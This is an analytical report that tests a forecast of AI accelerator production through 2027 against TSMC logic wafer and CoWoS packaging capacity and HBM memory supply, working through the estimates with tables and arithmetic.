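Equipment shortages could delay these plans. In July TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion, because it had worked with its equipment suppliers well in advance. In October it acknowledged that equipment was in tight supply, but kept its 2026 budget of $60 to $64 billion. It had said in July that 70 to 80 percent of this budget would go to advanced processes. Much of that spending will add wafers only after 2027, because new plants take so long to build.

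N2, the 2-nanometre process that follows N3, is expanding faster. TrendForce reported 30,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and nearly 100,000 by the end of 2026, and TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gave a similar figure in August. Tom's Hardware arrived at about 90,000, working from TSMC's statement that N2's first-year capacity would be 45 percent higher than N3's. In October Wei said yearly capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027.

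N2 output is still well below the year-end rate. N2 brought in about $3.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which would correspond to 53,000 wafers a month at N3's old price of $20,000 per wafer. N2 wafers presumably cost more, so actual output was probably lower.

Nvidia designed Rubin for N3, so N2 wafers can add to Rubin production only indirectly, if phone makers move their newest processors to N2 and free some N3 capacity. But AI chip designers are also competing for N2 capacity. SemiAnalysis projects that Apple, which used nearly all of TSMC's N3 capacity when N3 was the leading edge, will have less than half of N2 capacity.

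### Dean's argument that wafers would not be the limit

Dean argued in April 2025 that wafers were very unlikely to hold back AI chip production before 2028. Dean estimated that AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's combined N3 and N5 capacity in 2023, and these lines reportedly sometimes ran at as little as 70 percent of capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of the capacity by 2027. That figure excluded new capacity, which Dean expected to add about 15 percent a year.

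The arithmetic is slightly off. Doubling 3 percent four times gives 48 percent, and the starting share would have to be 2.5 percent to end at 40. But the difference has little effect on the conclusion, because 15 percent annual growth in capacity brings the 48 percent down to 27.

Yearly doubling was also a generous assumption. In Dean's own production table, chip area grows 8.3-fold from 2023 to 2027, compared with 16-fold if it doubled every year. TSMC said at its 2026 symposium that it expected wafer demand for AI accelerators to grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or by a factor of about 1.8 a year. Two doublings from 3 percent would have put AI's share at 12 percent in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates it at about 10 percent.

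Dean's figures for total capacity contain two errors that partly cancel out. The starting estimate of 2.5 million wafers in 2023 is probably too high, since Epoch AI's method gives only 2.2 million for 2024, after another year of expansion. But capacity has grown faster than the 15 percent a year Dean assumes. Dean's numbers imply 4.4 million N3 and N5 wafers in 2027, while TSMC's growth rate implies 5.4 million. The high-count case at low yields would need about a fifth of the 5.4 million.

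Dean was right that TSMC would make far more leading-edge wafers than AI chips needed. His assumption that AI companies could get more of them whenever they wanted is weaker. It depends on the lines having spare capacity, as some reportedly did around 2023, and on N3 and N5 wafers being interchangeable. By 2026 the N3 lines were full, and a chip designed for N3 can't simply be moved to an N5 line.

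Suppose AI chips take 20 percent of a plant's wafers. If the plant runs at 70 percent of capacity, TSMC can double the supply of AI chips within months by running idle machines, without taking wafers from other customers. If the plant is full, doubling AI's share to 40 percent means taking a quarter of everyone else's wafers.

AI chip designers can pay more than phone makers, but this gives them only a limited advantage because TSMC doesn't auction its wafers. Wei said in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among customers when capacity is tight, and in July that it would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers could not survive that. A 15 percent price increase is unlikely to drive many customers away. He also said in July that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers so that the supply of AI accelerators and ordinary processors stayed in balance.

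AI companies also could not easily switch to another foundry. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has 85 to 95 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. According to Wei, switching takes about five years, from learning the new foundry's technology and making test chips to full production. Wei has an interest in saying so, but even a switch that took half as long would have been too slow to add many chips by the end of 2027.

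### Why N3 was short in 2026

In January 2026, Wei said cloud companies had told TSMC that its silicon was their bottleneck and that they had planned their power supplies years earlier (quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*). In April, Wei expected supply to stay "very tight" and in July called the gap between demand and supply big. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that N3 was still in short supply.

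The main reason is that many products moved to N3 at about the same time. Nvidia moved from N5 with Rubin. Google's TPU v7 uses N3, and the v8 will too. According to Chen, Amazon, whose Trainium2 uses N5, has recently received more N3 capacity for its chip unit, Annapurna. Top-end phones and some car and household electronics already used N3. TSMC had planned N3 with a fixed target, as it had for earlier processes, and announced the three extra plants only in April 2026.

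AI data centres also need N3 for chips that add no H100e under Dean's definition and so don't count towards the forecast. AI agents, which carry out tasks by running software, need ordinary processors as well as accelerators. I/O Fund, an investment research site, lists new server processors from Arm, Amazon and Microsoft among the products competing for N3. TSMC also uses N3 to make some of the base dies for HBM, the bottom layers that control the memory stacks.

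*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), gives the most detailed public estimate of how N3 output is divided. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis puts AI-related chips at just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. SemiAnalysis also expected N3 lines to run at over 100 percent of effective capacity in the second half of 2026, which is possible because TSMC can do some steps for N3 wafers in other plants.

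Those percentages are much higher than the forecast requires. 86 percent of the lower estimate of N3 output in 2027 is about 1.9 million wafers. The reference case needs 0.5 million of these, or 27 percent, at middle yields. The high-count case needs 40 percent at middle yields and 60 percent at low yields. The actual margin depends on how many of the AI-related wafers go to accelerators and how many go to server processors, network chips and other parts.

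Just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 is about 1.1 million wafers, and accelerators seem to account for a minority of them. I/O Fund cites an estimate of 3.3 million TPUs shipped that year, which would need 165,000 wafers at middle yields if a TPU has about as much silicon as a Rubin. Early Rubins and Amazon's chips would add to that, but probably not enough to make up most of the 1.1 million. If accelerators also accounted for a minority in 2027, the reference case would still fit, but the high-count case at low yields would not.

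Accelerators should make up a larger share of N3 production in 2027, when Rubin replaces Blackwell and Nvidia's main product moves to that node. The estimate I/O Fund cites also has TPU shipments rising to 5.1 million. At 2.3 H100e per TPU v7, these chips alone would provide about 12 million H100e, a fifth of the forecast's production for the year.

Phone makers may also give up some N3 capacity, because high memory prices have weakened demand for phones. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of their N3 wafers to AI would allow for about 700,000 more Rubins, or 1.5 million more TPUs. However, 700,000 Rubins are only 7 percent of the reference case. TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips also hasn't declined steadily. It fell by 4 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and then rose by 10 percent in the third.

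The shortage is also hard to measure, because it partly reflects what customers say they want. Wei joked in July that every customer tells the truth about its needs but that "all the truth together is not a truth". He said TSMC checks the progress of data centres to make sure its chips will not sit in storage. More importantly, supply can fall short of demand and still match the forecast. AI companies could want twice as many chips as Dean predicted, get only as many as he predicted, and complain of a severe shortage.

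Dean expected wafers to become a constraint only after 2027, when growth in chip production would slow from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year. N3 supply became tight sooner. But TSMC plans to expand faster after 2027 than Dean assumed. It intends to increase capacity for N2 and A16, a later version of the same process, by 70 percent a year through 2028.

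## CoWoS packaging: what the forecast needs and what TSMC is building

At mid-range yields, a logic wafer produces about 40 good dies of the size Nvidia uses in Blackwell and Rubin. A CoWoS wafer produces far fewer finished packages, because each package holds two of those dies and eight stacks of memory.

### How many packages fit on a wafer

TSMC makes interposers on 300 mm wafers, as it does chips. It attaches the logic dies and memory stacks while the interposer wafer is still whole, then cuts the wafer into separate packages. The number of packages per wafer depends on the size of the interposer, which has to be big enough to hold all the dies and memory stacks in a package. Engineers measure that size in reticles, each 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres.

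Epoch AI estimates the size of an interposer from its contents, by adding up the logic dies and the HBM stacks, which it takes to be 11 mm square. For the H100, with one die and six positions for memory, that gives

814 + 6 × 121 = 1,540 square millimetres

and for Blackwell, with two dies and eight stacks,

1,600 + 8 × 121 = 2,570 square millimetres.

If gaps between the parts add about a tenth, the H100's interposer measures roughly 49 by 35 mm and Blackwell's roughly 55 by 52 mm. The previous section's formula for logic dies is too crude for pieces this large, so it's better to count how many whole rectangles fit in straight rows and columns inside the wafer's usable circle, which is 294 mm across. That gives 28 interposers per wafer for the H100 and 16 for Blackwell.

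Rubin's interposer size is harder to estimate. Rubin has two dies of about the same size as Blackwell's and the same number of memory stacks, so it might fit on the same interposer. However, Live in the Future, a technology site, puts Rubin at 5.5 reticles and says a wafer may hold as few as four. Four is too low, since nine interposers of that size would fit and four would cover only 28 percent of the usable area. The 5.5-reticle estimate may also be too high, because TSMC's largest mass-produced version of CoWoS is that size and, according to Tom's Hardware, supports up to 12 HBM stacks, while Rubin has eight. Rubin could still need more room than Blackwell if its newer memory stacks are wider or if the package includes smaller dies beside the two main ones. A size of 4.5 reticles, between Blackwell's size and 5.5, gives 12 packages per wafer.

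| Chip | Interposer size | Packages per wafer | Logic per wafer (H100-sized units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.0 reticles | 28 | 28 |
| Blackwell | 3.3 reticles | 16 | 32 |
| Rubin, if as compact as Blackwell | 3.3 reticles | 16 | 32 |
| Rubin, middle value | 4.5 reticles | 12 | 24 |
| Rubin, if it fills the largest interposer | 5.5 reticles | 9 | 18 |

These are geometric estimates, since neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes the number of packages per wafer. They change in jumps because a wafer can't hold part of a package, so any square interposer between 4 and nearly 5 reticles gives 12 packages per wafer.

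A larger package makes better use of the wafer only if its performance rises by a larger proportion than its area. A CoWoS wafer of H100s provides 28 H100e before losses, and a wafer of Blackwells provides 40. A wafer of Rubins provides 48 in 16-bit arithmetic at the middle value, but only 36 if the interposer is 5.5 reticles. In that case, TSMC would need more packaging capacity for Rubin than for Blackwell to deliver the same 16-bit computing power.

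### Wafers needed in 2026 and 2027

The number of CoWoS wafers is

wafers = packages ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

With the middle packaging yield of 95 percent used for logic wafers, the reference case of 10 million Rubins in 2027 needs

10 million ÷ (12 × 0.95) = 0.88 million wafers.

| Case | 16 packages per wafer | 12 packages per wafer | 9 packages per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, reference case (10 million Blackwells) | 0.66 million | – | – |
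| 2027, reference case (10 million Rubins) | 0.66 million | 0.88 million | 1.17 million |
| 2027, high-count case (15 million Rubins) | 0.99 million | 1.32 million | 1.75 million |

Packaging yield has little effect on the number of wafers needed. At 12 packages per wafer, raising yield from 90 to 98 percent lowers the reference case from 0.93 to 0.85 million wafers, whereas the uncertainty about Rubin's interposer changes the result by almost a factor of two. TSMC loses only a few percent of packages during assembly, a far smaller share than for logic dies.

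### TSMC's guidance and the reported capacity

TSMC says how fast its CoWoS capacity is growing but doesn't publish the capacity itself, so any figure in wafers comes from analysts or the press.

| | Guidance from TSMC | Reported by analysts and the press |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity so far | No figure in wafers | 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025 |
| End of 2026 | No figure in wafers | About 130,000 a month |
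| 2027 | Growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027 | At least 200,000 a month; optimists expect 240,000–260,000 |
| Shortage | Packaging limits customers' growth (July 2026) | Supply about 20% short in June 2026, 10% by the end of the year |
| Expansion | 10–20% of the 2026 budget for packaging, testing, masks and other items | Equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive |

TSMC gave the growth rate, more than 80 percent a year, at its technology symposium in May 2026. Five years of 80 percent growth multiply capacity by 19, so if TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, its 2022 capacity would have been about 10,600 a month. This is plausible, because analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI put capacity at 13,000 to 16,000 a month at the end of 2023. But growth of more than 80 percent is also compatible with 250,000 a month in 2027, so the guidance supports the reported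 range without narrowing it.

The figures for 2026 and 2027 come largely from makers of packaging equipment, who need to know how many machines TSMC will buy. *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (东方财富网, 2026) is a Chinese summary of a report from the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes. According to the summary, TSMC had planned 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 but is now set to exceed 130,000, and equipment makers regard its 2027 target of about 200,000 as a minimum. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) appeared in DigiTimes on the same day with the same 2027 figure, so the two articles are effectively one source.

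Other reports roughly agree. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026 and says TSMC plans to add more than 60 percent by 2027, which would mean more than 208,000 if it starts from 130,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which relays a Taiwanese news site, also gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 but projects that capacity won't reach 260,000 until 2028, so the optimists' figure for December 2027 may be a year early.

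TSMC's statements about yield suggest these lines work well. The company says its 5.5-reticle packages have yields above 98 percent. On the October 2026 earnings call, Wei said TSMC was already making five-reticle packages in volume with very good yields, and that he believed no other company could do so (张). He also said TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide, but these include logic plants, and TSMC gave no separate figure for CoWoS.

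In July 2026, Wei told analysts that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC), and Chen reported in September that CoWoS capacity remained in short supply. TSMC has also considered charging more, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. A 20 percent increase would hardly reduce demand, because it would add only about $220 to the cost of each Blackwell accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC charges about $17,000 for a wafer of CoWoS-L, the version that joins Blackwell's two dies, which works out to roughly $1,100 per Blackwell.

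### From year-end rates to yearly output

TSMC will start 2027 at about 130,000 wafers a month. If capacity rises steadily to 200,000 by December,

yearly output = 12 × (rate at the start + rate at the end) ÷ 2

and for 2027 this gives 12 × 165,000, or 1.98 million wafers. The table uses the middle of each reported range.

| Year | Rate at start (wafers a month) | Rate at end (wafers a month) | Yearly output | Output for chips delivered that year |
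|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,500 | 37,500 | 0.31 million | 0.27 million |
| 2025 | 37,500 | 70,000 | 0.65 million | 0.59 million |
| 2026 | 70,000 | 130,000 | 1.20 million | 1.09 million |
| 2027, reported target | 130,000 | 200,000 | 1.98 million | 1.85 million |
| 2027, optimists | 130,000 | 250,000 | 2.28 million | 2.07 million |

The last column allows for the eight weeks between packaging and sale, so output after early November counts towards the next year's deliveries.

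The Machine Behind AI, a website about the AI supply chain, puts worldwide CoWoS demand at 370,000 wafers in 2024, 670,000 in 2025 and 1 million in 2026. The interpolated output is 16 percent lower than this in 2024, 4 percent lower in 2025 and 20 percent higher in 2026. This is only a partial check because demand and output are different quantities, though they shouldn't be far apart in years of shortage. The 2026 projection may also date from before TSMC raised its plans.

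For 2026, the reference case needs 0.66 million of the 1.09 million wafers, or 60 percent. For 2027, it needs 48 percent of the 1.85 million wafers at 12 packages per wafer and 63 percent at 9, while the high-count case needs 71 percent at 12 and 95 percent at 9. The reference case doesn't depend on further expansion, because if TSMC stayed at 130,000 wafers a month throughout 2027, it would still package about 1.55 million wafers for that year's deliveries.

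A steady rise in capacity through 2027 is an assumption, and late equipment could delay it. In July 2026 TSMC had not yet divided its orders among suppliers, who worried about delivering on time. With lead times of seven to nine months, machines ordered in August 2026 would arrive between March and May 2027, and TSMC would then have to install and test them. If capacity stayed at 130,000 wafers a month until the end of June and then climbed to 200,000 by December, output for 2027 deliveries would be 1.65 million instead of 1.85 million. Machines ordered after about April 2027 would arrive too late to package anything for delivery that year.

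### Other products that use CoWoS

Some of these wafers will go to products that add nothing to the forecast's total. The largest new user is AMD, which designs both accelerators and server processors. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that the bank Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 because AI agents need more ordinary processors. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* cites analysts' estimates that Venice, AMD's next server processor, would go from using around 50,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 to 270,000 in 2027, about 14 percent of TSMC's CoWoS output that year.

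A forecast based on past shares can easily miss processors' demand for CoWoS, because processors used to need only conventional packaging. Accelerators from the four big designers took most of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025, but their share could fall in 2027 even as the number of accelerators grows quickly.

If Venice takes 270,000 of the 1.85 million wafers, and network chips and other products take another 10 percent, about 1.4 million remain for accelerators.

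| 2027 case | Share of 1.4 million wafers at 16 per wafer | At 12 per wafer | At 9 per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference case | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| High-count case | 71% | 94% | 126% |

The reference case fits in every column. The high-count case barely fits at the middle value, and doesn't fit if Rubin fills a 5.5-reticle interposer. Even the optimists' capacity would be too small for that, because it would leave about 1.6 million wafers for accelerators and the high-count case would use 1.75 million. If new lines open only in the second half of 2027, about 1.2 million wafers would remain, which is barely enough for the reference case at 9 packages per wafer and too few for the high-count case at 12.

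The same analysts expect Nvidia alone to need around 1.2 million CoWoS wafers in 2027, 57 percent more than in 2026. At 95 percent yield, that would be enough for 13.7 million Rubins at 12 packages per wafer, or about 10.3 million at 9 per wafer. The reference case assumes 10 million accelerators for the whole world. Nvidia may use some of the wafers for other chips, and TSMC may not allocate it that many. Still, 1.2 million wafers would be hard to reconcile with a world total much below the reference case.

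Nvidia's growth also fits the interpolated supply. An increase of 57 percent to 1.2 million wafers in 2027 implies that Nvidia would use about 0.76 million in 2026, or 64 percent of TSMC's output. Its share would then fall to 61 percent in 2027, a small decline like the one Morgan Stanley expects.

### Packaging outside TSMC

TSMC can share this work with independent packaging companies, called OSATs (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test), which have long handled simpler chips and are now building lines for AI accelerators. TrendForce's June report projects that they will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry total close to 200,000. Live in the Future says that ASE, the largest OSAT, expects its advanced packaging revenue to double in 2026 as TSMC passes on work it can't fit in. AsiaAI.FYI says chip designers are also turning to Amkor,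 an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry.

At full output for a year, the outside companies' 55,000 wafers a month would add 0.66 million wafers to TSMC's 1.98 million, more than enough to cover the shortfall of about 0.35 million in the high-count case at 9 packages per wafer. But adding the two figures may count some packages twice, at TSMC and again at its partner, because outside companies may do only part of the process, such as mounting finished interposers on their bases. They also have less experience with the largest interposers, and a new line for such packages may start with low yields. Their capacity could raise supply above TSMC's own, but not by the full 0.66 million.

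Intel offers a different technology called EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small pieces of silicon embedded in the package's base, so the package needs no large interposer. When an analyst asked in July whether a newer version, EMIB-T, was a threat, Wei said that the technology looked good "according to the newspaper" and that he hoped it would succeed. TSMC could benefit from Intel's success because it earns most of its money from logic wafers, and a customer that can't get a package has less reason to buy the wafer. Wei's answer is good evidence that the shortage is real, since companies seldom encourage customers to use a competitor when they have room to serve them. It doesn't help much in estimating how many packages Intel can make.

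Several companies also want to replace round wafers with rectangular panels, which waste less space at the edges and can hold more large packages. TrendForce describes a version from the Taiwanese company Powertech, which industry sources estimate costs about 30 percent less to produce than CoWoS-L. TSMC's version, CoPoS ("chip on panel on substrate"), was due for pilot production in mid-2027 and mass production in 2028 or 2029. Neither version is likely to matter much for chips delivered in 2027. According to I-Connect007, TrendForce expects CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028.

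TSMC is also expanding packaging in the United States. It expected to begin work in 2026 on its first packaging plant in Arizona, and in July it announced that it would invest another $100 billion there in logic and packaging plants. A packaging plant started in 2026 is unlikely to add much capacity by November 2027.

### Testing Dean's packaging argument

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit the growth of chip production to 1.65 times a year. For packaging, he started from reports that TSMC had expanded capacity about 2.5-fold in 2024 and planned to expand it 1.6-fold a year through 2026. He thought that TSMC would beat its plan and double capacity each year. He then divided by 1.2 for the growing difficulty of the work:

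2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67, which he entered as 1.65.

Reported CoWoS capacity supports the forecast's starting point. It grew by a factor of 2.6, from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024.

The assumption that capacity would double each year was slightly too high. Reported capacity grew 1.86-fold a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. In 2027 it grows 1.54-fold if TSMC reaches 200,000 wafers a month, or 1.92-fold on the optimists' figure. Yearly output, which matters more for the number of chips, grows from 0.31 million wafers in 2024 to 1.98 million in 2027. That is a 6.3-fold increase over three years, or 1.85-fold a year, whereas doubling each year would give an eightfold increase.

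Dean still came much closer than he would have by relying on TSMC's announced plan. At the plan's growth rate of 1.6 times a year, capacity would have reached 96,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 instead of 130,000. He expected restraint because TSMC foresaw AI demand growing by only about 50 percent a year, but TSMC has since raised that outlook. Its January guidance was for AI growth in the mid to high 50s percent a year over five years. On the July call, Wei said growth would be stronger than that but declined to give a new number.

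The factor of 1.2 for difficulty is harder to test, because difficulty can take several forms. Dean gave lower yields as one example, but yields have not fallen steadily. According to Epoch AI, CoWoS-L had lower yields when TSMC introduced it for Blackwell, but a change to one of the masks (the templates for printing circuits) solved the problem by late 2024. TSMC now reports a yield of 98 percent. A new design can lower yields temporarily without reducing output year after year.

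Difficulty could also mean that each accelerator takes up more of a wafer. A wafer holds 28 H100s but only 12 Rubins, so the number of packages per wafer falls by a factor of 2.3 in three years, or about 1.33 a year. That is a larger loss than Dean allowed, but his 1.65 applies to chip area, and a Rubin has twice as much logic as an H100. Measured in H100-sized units, a CoWoS wafer's capacity falls from 28 to 24, a factor of only 1.05 a year. If Rubin's interposer is 5.5 reticles, the factor is 1.16 a year, which is still less than Dean allowed.

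| Yearly growth, 2024 to 2027 | Dean | Reported target, 12 Rubins per wafer | Reported target, 9 Rubins per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers | 2.0 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Reduction for difficulty | 1.2 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| Packaged chip area | 1.65 | 1.76 | 1.60 |

Dean overestimated both the growth in wafers and the loss to difficulty, but the two errors roughly cancel out, so his figure of 1.65 lies within the range that the reported capacity implies. This comparison treats the H100 as typical of 2024 and Rubin as typical of 2027, although TSMC also packages Google's and Amazon's chips, whose interposers differ in size.

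The forecast could again become harder to meet if designers adopt much larger packages. TSMC plans a 9.5-reticle interposer in 2027 and a 14-reticle one in 2028. Only about five 9.5-reticle interposers would fit on a wafer. The effect on the forecast would depend on how many logic dies each package carried. With four large dies each, five packages would hold 20 H100-sized units, fewer than the 24 on a wafer of Rubins at the middle value.

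The growth rate gives the right total only if the 2024 figure is also right. Dean estimated that factories made 5.5 million H100-sized units of AI chips that year. The 270,000 CoWoS wafers available for 2024 deliveries could have held about 7 million H100s at 95 percent yield. Other products used some of that capacity, and early CoWoS-L lines had lower yields, so 5.5 million is reasonable and perhaps cautious. At 12 Rubins per wafer, the 25 million units in Dean's table for 2027 would need 1.1 million wafers, or 79 percent of the 1.4 million that accelerators might get.

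## High-bandwidth memory: what the forecast needs and what SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron plan

TSMC can't start packaging an accelerator until its memory arrives, and memory was already the scarcest input in the second half of 2025. For 2027, the reference case requires HBM for 10 million packages, and the high-count case requires enough for 15 million. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron don't say how many stacks they make a year, so any estimate of supply has to start from market values, prices and analysts' growth rates.

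### Stacks and gigabytes

Rubin has eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation in mass production. Together they hold 288 gigabytes (GB), according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 부족에 엔비디아도 사양 조정…'루빈 울트라' 메모리 축소 검토*, a Korean news report. That is 36 GB per stack, or 12 DRAM dies of 3 GB each. The conversion is

stacks = packages × stacks per package

gigabytes = stacks × dies per stack × gigabytes per die

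and for the 2027 reference case it gives

10 million × 8 = 80 million stacks

80 million × 12 × 3 GB = 2.88 billion GB.

At a packaging yield of 95 percent, suppliers have to deliver about 5 percent more memory than the finished packages contain, because the memory in a failed package is lost.

| Case | Stacks | Memory in finished packages | Memory including losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 reference case, all B200 | 80 million | 1.92 billion GB | 2.02 billion GB |
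| 2026 reference case, 80% B300 | 80 million | 2.69 billion GB | 2.83 billion GB |
| 2027 reference case | 80 million | 2.88 billion GB | 3.03 billion GB |
| 2027 area route (12.5 million Rubins) | 100 million | 3.60 billion GB | 3.79 billion GB |
| 2027 high-count case | 120 million | 4.32 billion GB | 4.55 billion GB |

The 2026 result depends on which Blackwell chips Nvidia sells. Epoch AI estimates that the B300, with 288 GB, made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025 and about 80 percent of the chips still in production in January 2026. The 80 percent row is therefore more realistic. That mix would require almost as much memory as the 2027 reference case, because a Rubin has no more memory than a B300.

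Other designers' chips can need more stacks for the same computing power: Amazon's Trainium2 uses about 6 stacks per H100e, compared with 3.2 for a B200. If Trainium2 supplied a tenth of the 25 million H100e in 2026, the number of stacks needed would rise from 80 million to 87 million.

### The 768-gigabyte chip in Dean's hardware table

Dean's production forecast doesn't specify how much memory a typical 2027 chip has, but a separate table, used to calculate how many AI researchers a company could run, lists an "R200 Ultra" for 2027 with 768 GB in 12 stacks of 16 dies each. If all 10 million packages in the reference case had that much, they would need 120 million stacks and 7.68 billion GB, or 8.08 billion GB with losses. That is 2.7 times as much memory as they would need if they matched the Rubin that Nvidia actually built.

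The amount of DRAM silicon would rise by less than the memory capacity. Each package would have twelve stacks of 16 dies, or 192 dies, twice as many as a Rubin. The rest of the increase in capacity would come from using dies that hold 4 GB instead of 3 GB.

Dean included this chip for its memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second, which Rubin reaches with eight stacks. HBM4 has 2,048 data connections per stack, twice as many as earlier generations (TrendForce, 2025). With eight stacks, each connection has to carry about 9.4 gigabits per second, whereas 6.3 would be enough with Dean's 12. Faster connections therefore provide the same bandwidth with a third fewer stacks, so the 768 GB figure is best treated as an upper limit.

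Specialised chips for running models could still push up the average HBM per H100e. Dean's typical example for 2027 has 17.8 terabytes of HBM and counts as 100 H100e, which is 178 GB per H100e. A Rubin has 48 GB per H100e if it counts as 6 H100e, and 72 GB if it counts as 4. If such specialised chips supplied the 5 million H100e that Dean added for AI-assisted design, they would need 0.89 billion GB of HBM, nearly a third of what all 10 million Rubins need.

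### From stacks to DRAM wafers

A stack covers about 11 by 11 mm, so a DRAM die in it has an area of roughly 121 square millimetres. With the same allowance for the wafer's edge as for logic dies, about 500 such dies fit on a 300 mm wafer. The number of finished stacks is

stacks per wafer = dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per stack × stacking yield

HBM makers keep their yields secret, so the example below assumes that 80 percent of dies work. It also assumes that each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly and that one bad layer ruins the stack. A 12-high stack then bonds correctly 89 percent of the time (0.99¹²).

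500 × 0.80 ÷ 12 × 0.89 = 29.5 stacks per wafer

| Stack height | Memory per stack (3 GB dies) | Stacking yield | Stacks per wafer | Memory per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 dies | 24 GB | 92% | 46 | 1,110 GB |
| 12 dies | 36 GB | 89% | 30 | 1,060 GB |
| 16 dies | 48 GB | 85% | 21 | 1,020 GB |

The 2027 reference case needs 84 million stacks, including those lost in packaging. At 29.5 stacks per wafer, that is about 2.9 million DRAM wafers, or 240,000 a month. The high-count case needs 4.3 million wafers, or 360,000 a month. For the same 10 million packages, TSMC would process about 0.5 million logic wafers and 0.9 million CoWoS wafers, so memory in the reference case needs roughly twice as many wafers as logic and CoWoS combined.

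These numbers depend heavily on the assumed yield, and also on die size. If only 60 percent of dies worked, the reference case would need 3.8 million wafers. If dies were a fifth larger, each wafer would hold about 415 instead of 500, and the total would rise to 3.4 million.

HBM also takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and the ratio rises with each generation, according to a Micron executive whose remarks S&P Global (2026) summarised. The wafers needed for 2.88 billion GB of HBM could instead produce at least 8.6 billion GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for about a billion phones with 8 GB each. Memory makers therefore have to weigh every increase in HBM output against sales to phone, computer and server companies.

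### What the three suppliers say about 2027

| | SK Hynix (28 October 2026) | Samsung (29 October 2026) | Micron (30 September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for 2027 | Volume and price settled with main customers | Sold out | Most of it under agreement |
| HBM4 | To overtake HBM3E, the previous generation, in the fourth quarter of 2026 | 60% of third-quarter HBM revenue | Over $1 billion of revenue by June 2026 |
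| HBM4E, the next generation | Samples delivered in the second quarter of 2026 | Production from the first half of 2027 | Production to increase in 2027 |
| Expected shortage | To 2030 | Through 2028 | No end in sight |

SK Hynix made the broadest claim, saying on its October 2026 earnings call that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029 and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Its signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The rest depends on orders still under negotiation, although SK Hynix said these reflect specific purchasing plans and are very likely to go through. Customers may also ask several suppliers for the same memory when they fear a shortage, so they might not buy as much as they request.

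SK Hynix is adding some capacity in time for 2027. Its M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, will reach full capacity by the end of 2026 and will increase HBM4 output, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. Yields are also helping, and the company raised its HBM4 yield target after exceeding the original one, according to 권 and 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*.

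SK Hynix plans to spend much more in 2027 than in 2026 on equipment, infrastructure and its first plant in Yongin. But its managers warned that more investment and more plants won't automatically increase supply, because complex products such as HBM use more production resources and moving to finer circuits adds fewer bits than it used to. At Yongin and at its new M17 plant in Cheongju, the company will finish the buildings early, open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment as demand requires. 권 reports that SK Hynix plans to double its memory capacity in five years. That is only about 15 percent a year, though the part used for HBM could grow faster.

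Samsung has settled prices for all its 2027 HBM and is still receiving requests for more, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Its HBM4 revenue more than tripled between the second and third quarters of 2026. It plans to start making HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase output in the second half. Samsung also said supply is physically limited because HBM4E and its successor, HBM5, have larger dies and more layers of metal wiring than earlier generations, so each wafer holds fewer dies and takes longer to process.

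Samsung's recovery makes one simplification in Dean's forecast less reliable. Dean focused on SK Hynix because it had about 60 percent of the HBM market, and expected the other makers to follow similar trends. 권 and 박 report that the investment firm Bernstein has since estimated that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A forecast based on SK Hynix's growth alone would have missed much of the new supply.

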